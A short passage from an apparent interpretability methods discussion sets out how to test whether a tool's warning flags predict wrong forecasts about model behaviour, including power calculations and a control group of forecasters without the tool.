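Researchers can test a warning without confirming any mechanism. They could add it to the sealed test of interventions described earlier. They would fix its threshold on planted mechanisms, including some spread over many components, and then record which forecasts about natural behaviours carry a warning. Suppose forecasts are right 90% of the time without a warning and 60% of the time with one. With 50 forecasts of each kind, the 30-point gap is nearly four times its standard error, so the test would probably detect it. If the rates were 75% and 65%, the test would need several hundred forecasts of each kind.

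The test also needs forecasters without the tool. If they too make more mistakes on the flagged cases than on the others, the warning may only identify behaviours that are hard for anyone to predict. That would still be useful, but to show where the tool works, the tool would have to improve forecasts more on the cases without a warning. The test should include many cases driven by attention, suppressed features and unusual text, since a neat explanation is known to be capable of going wrong in these ways.
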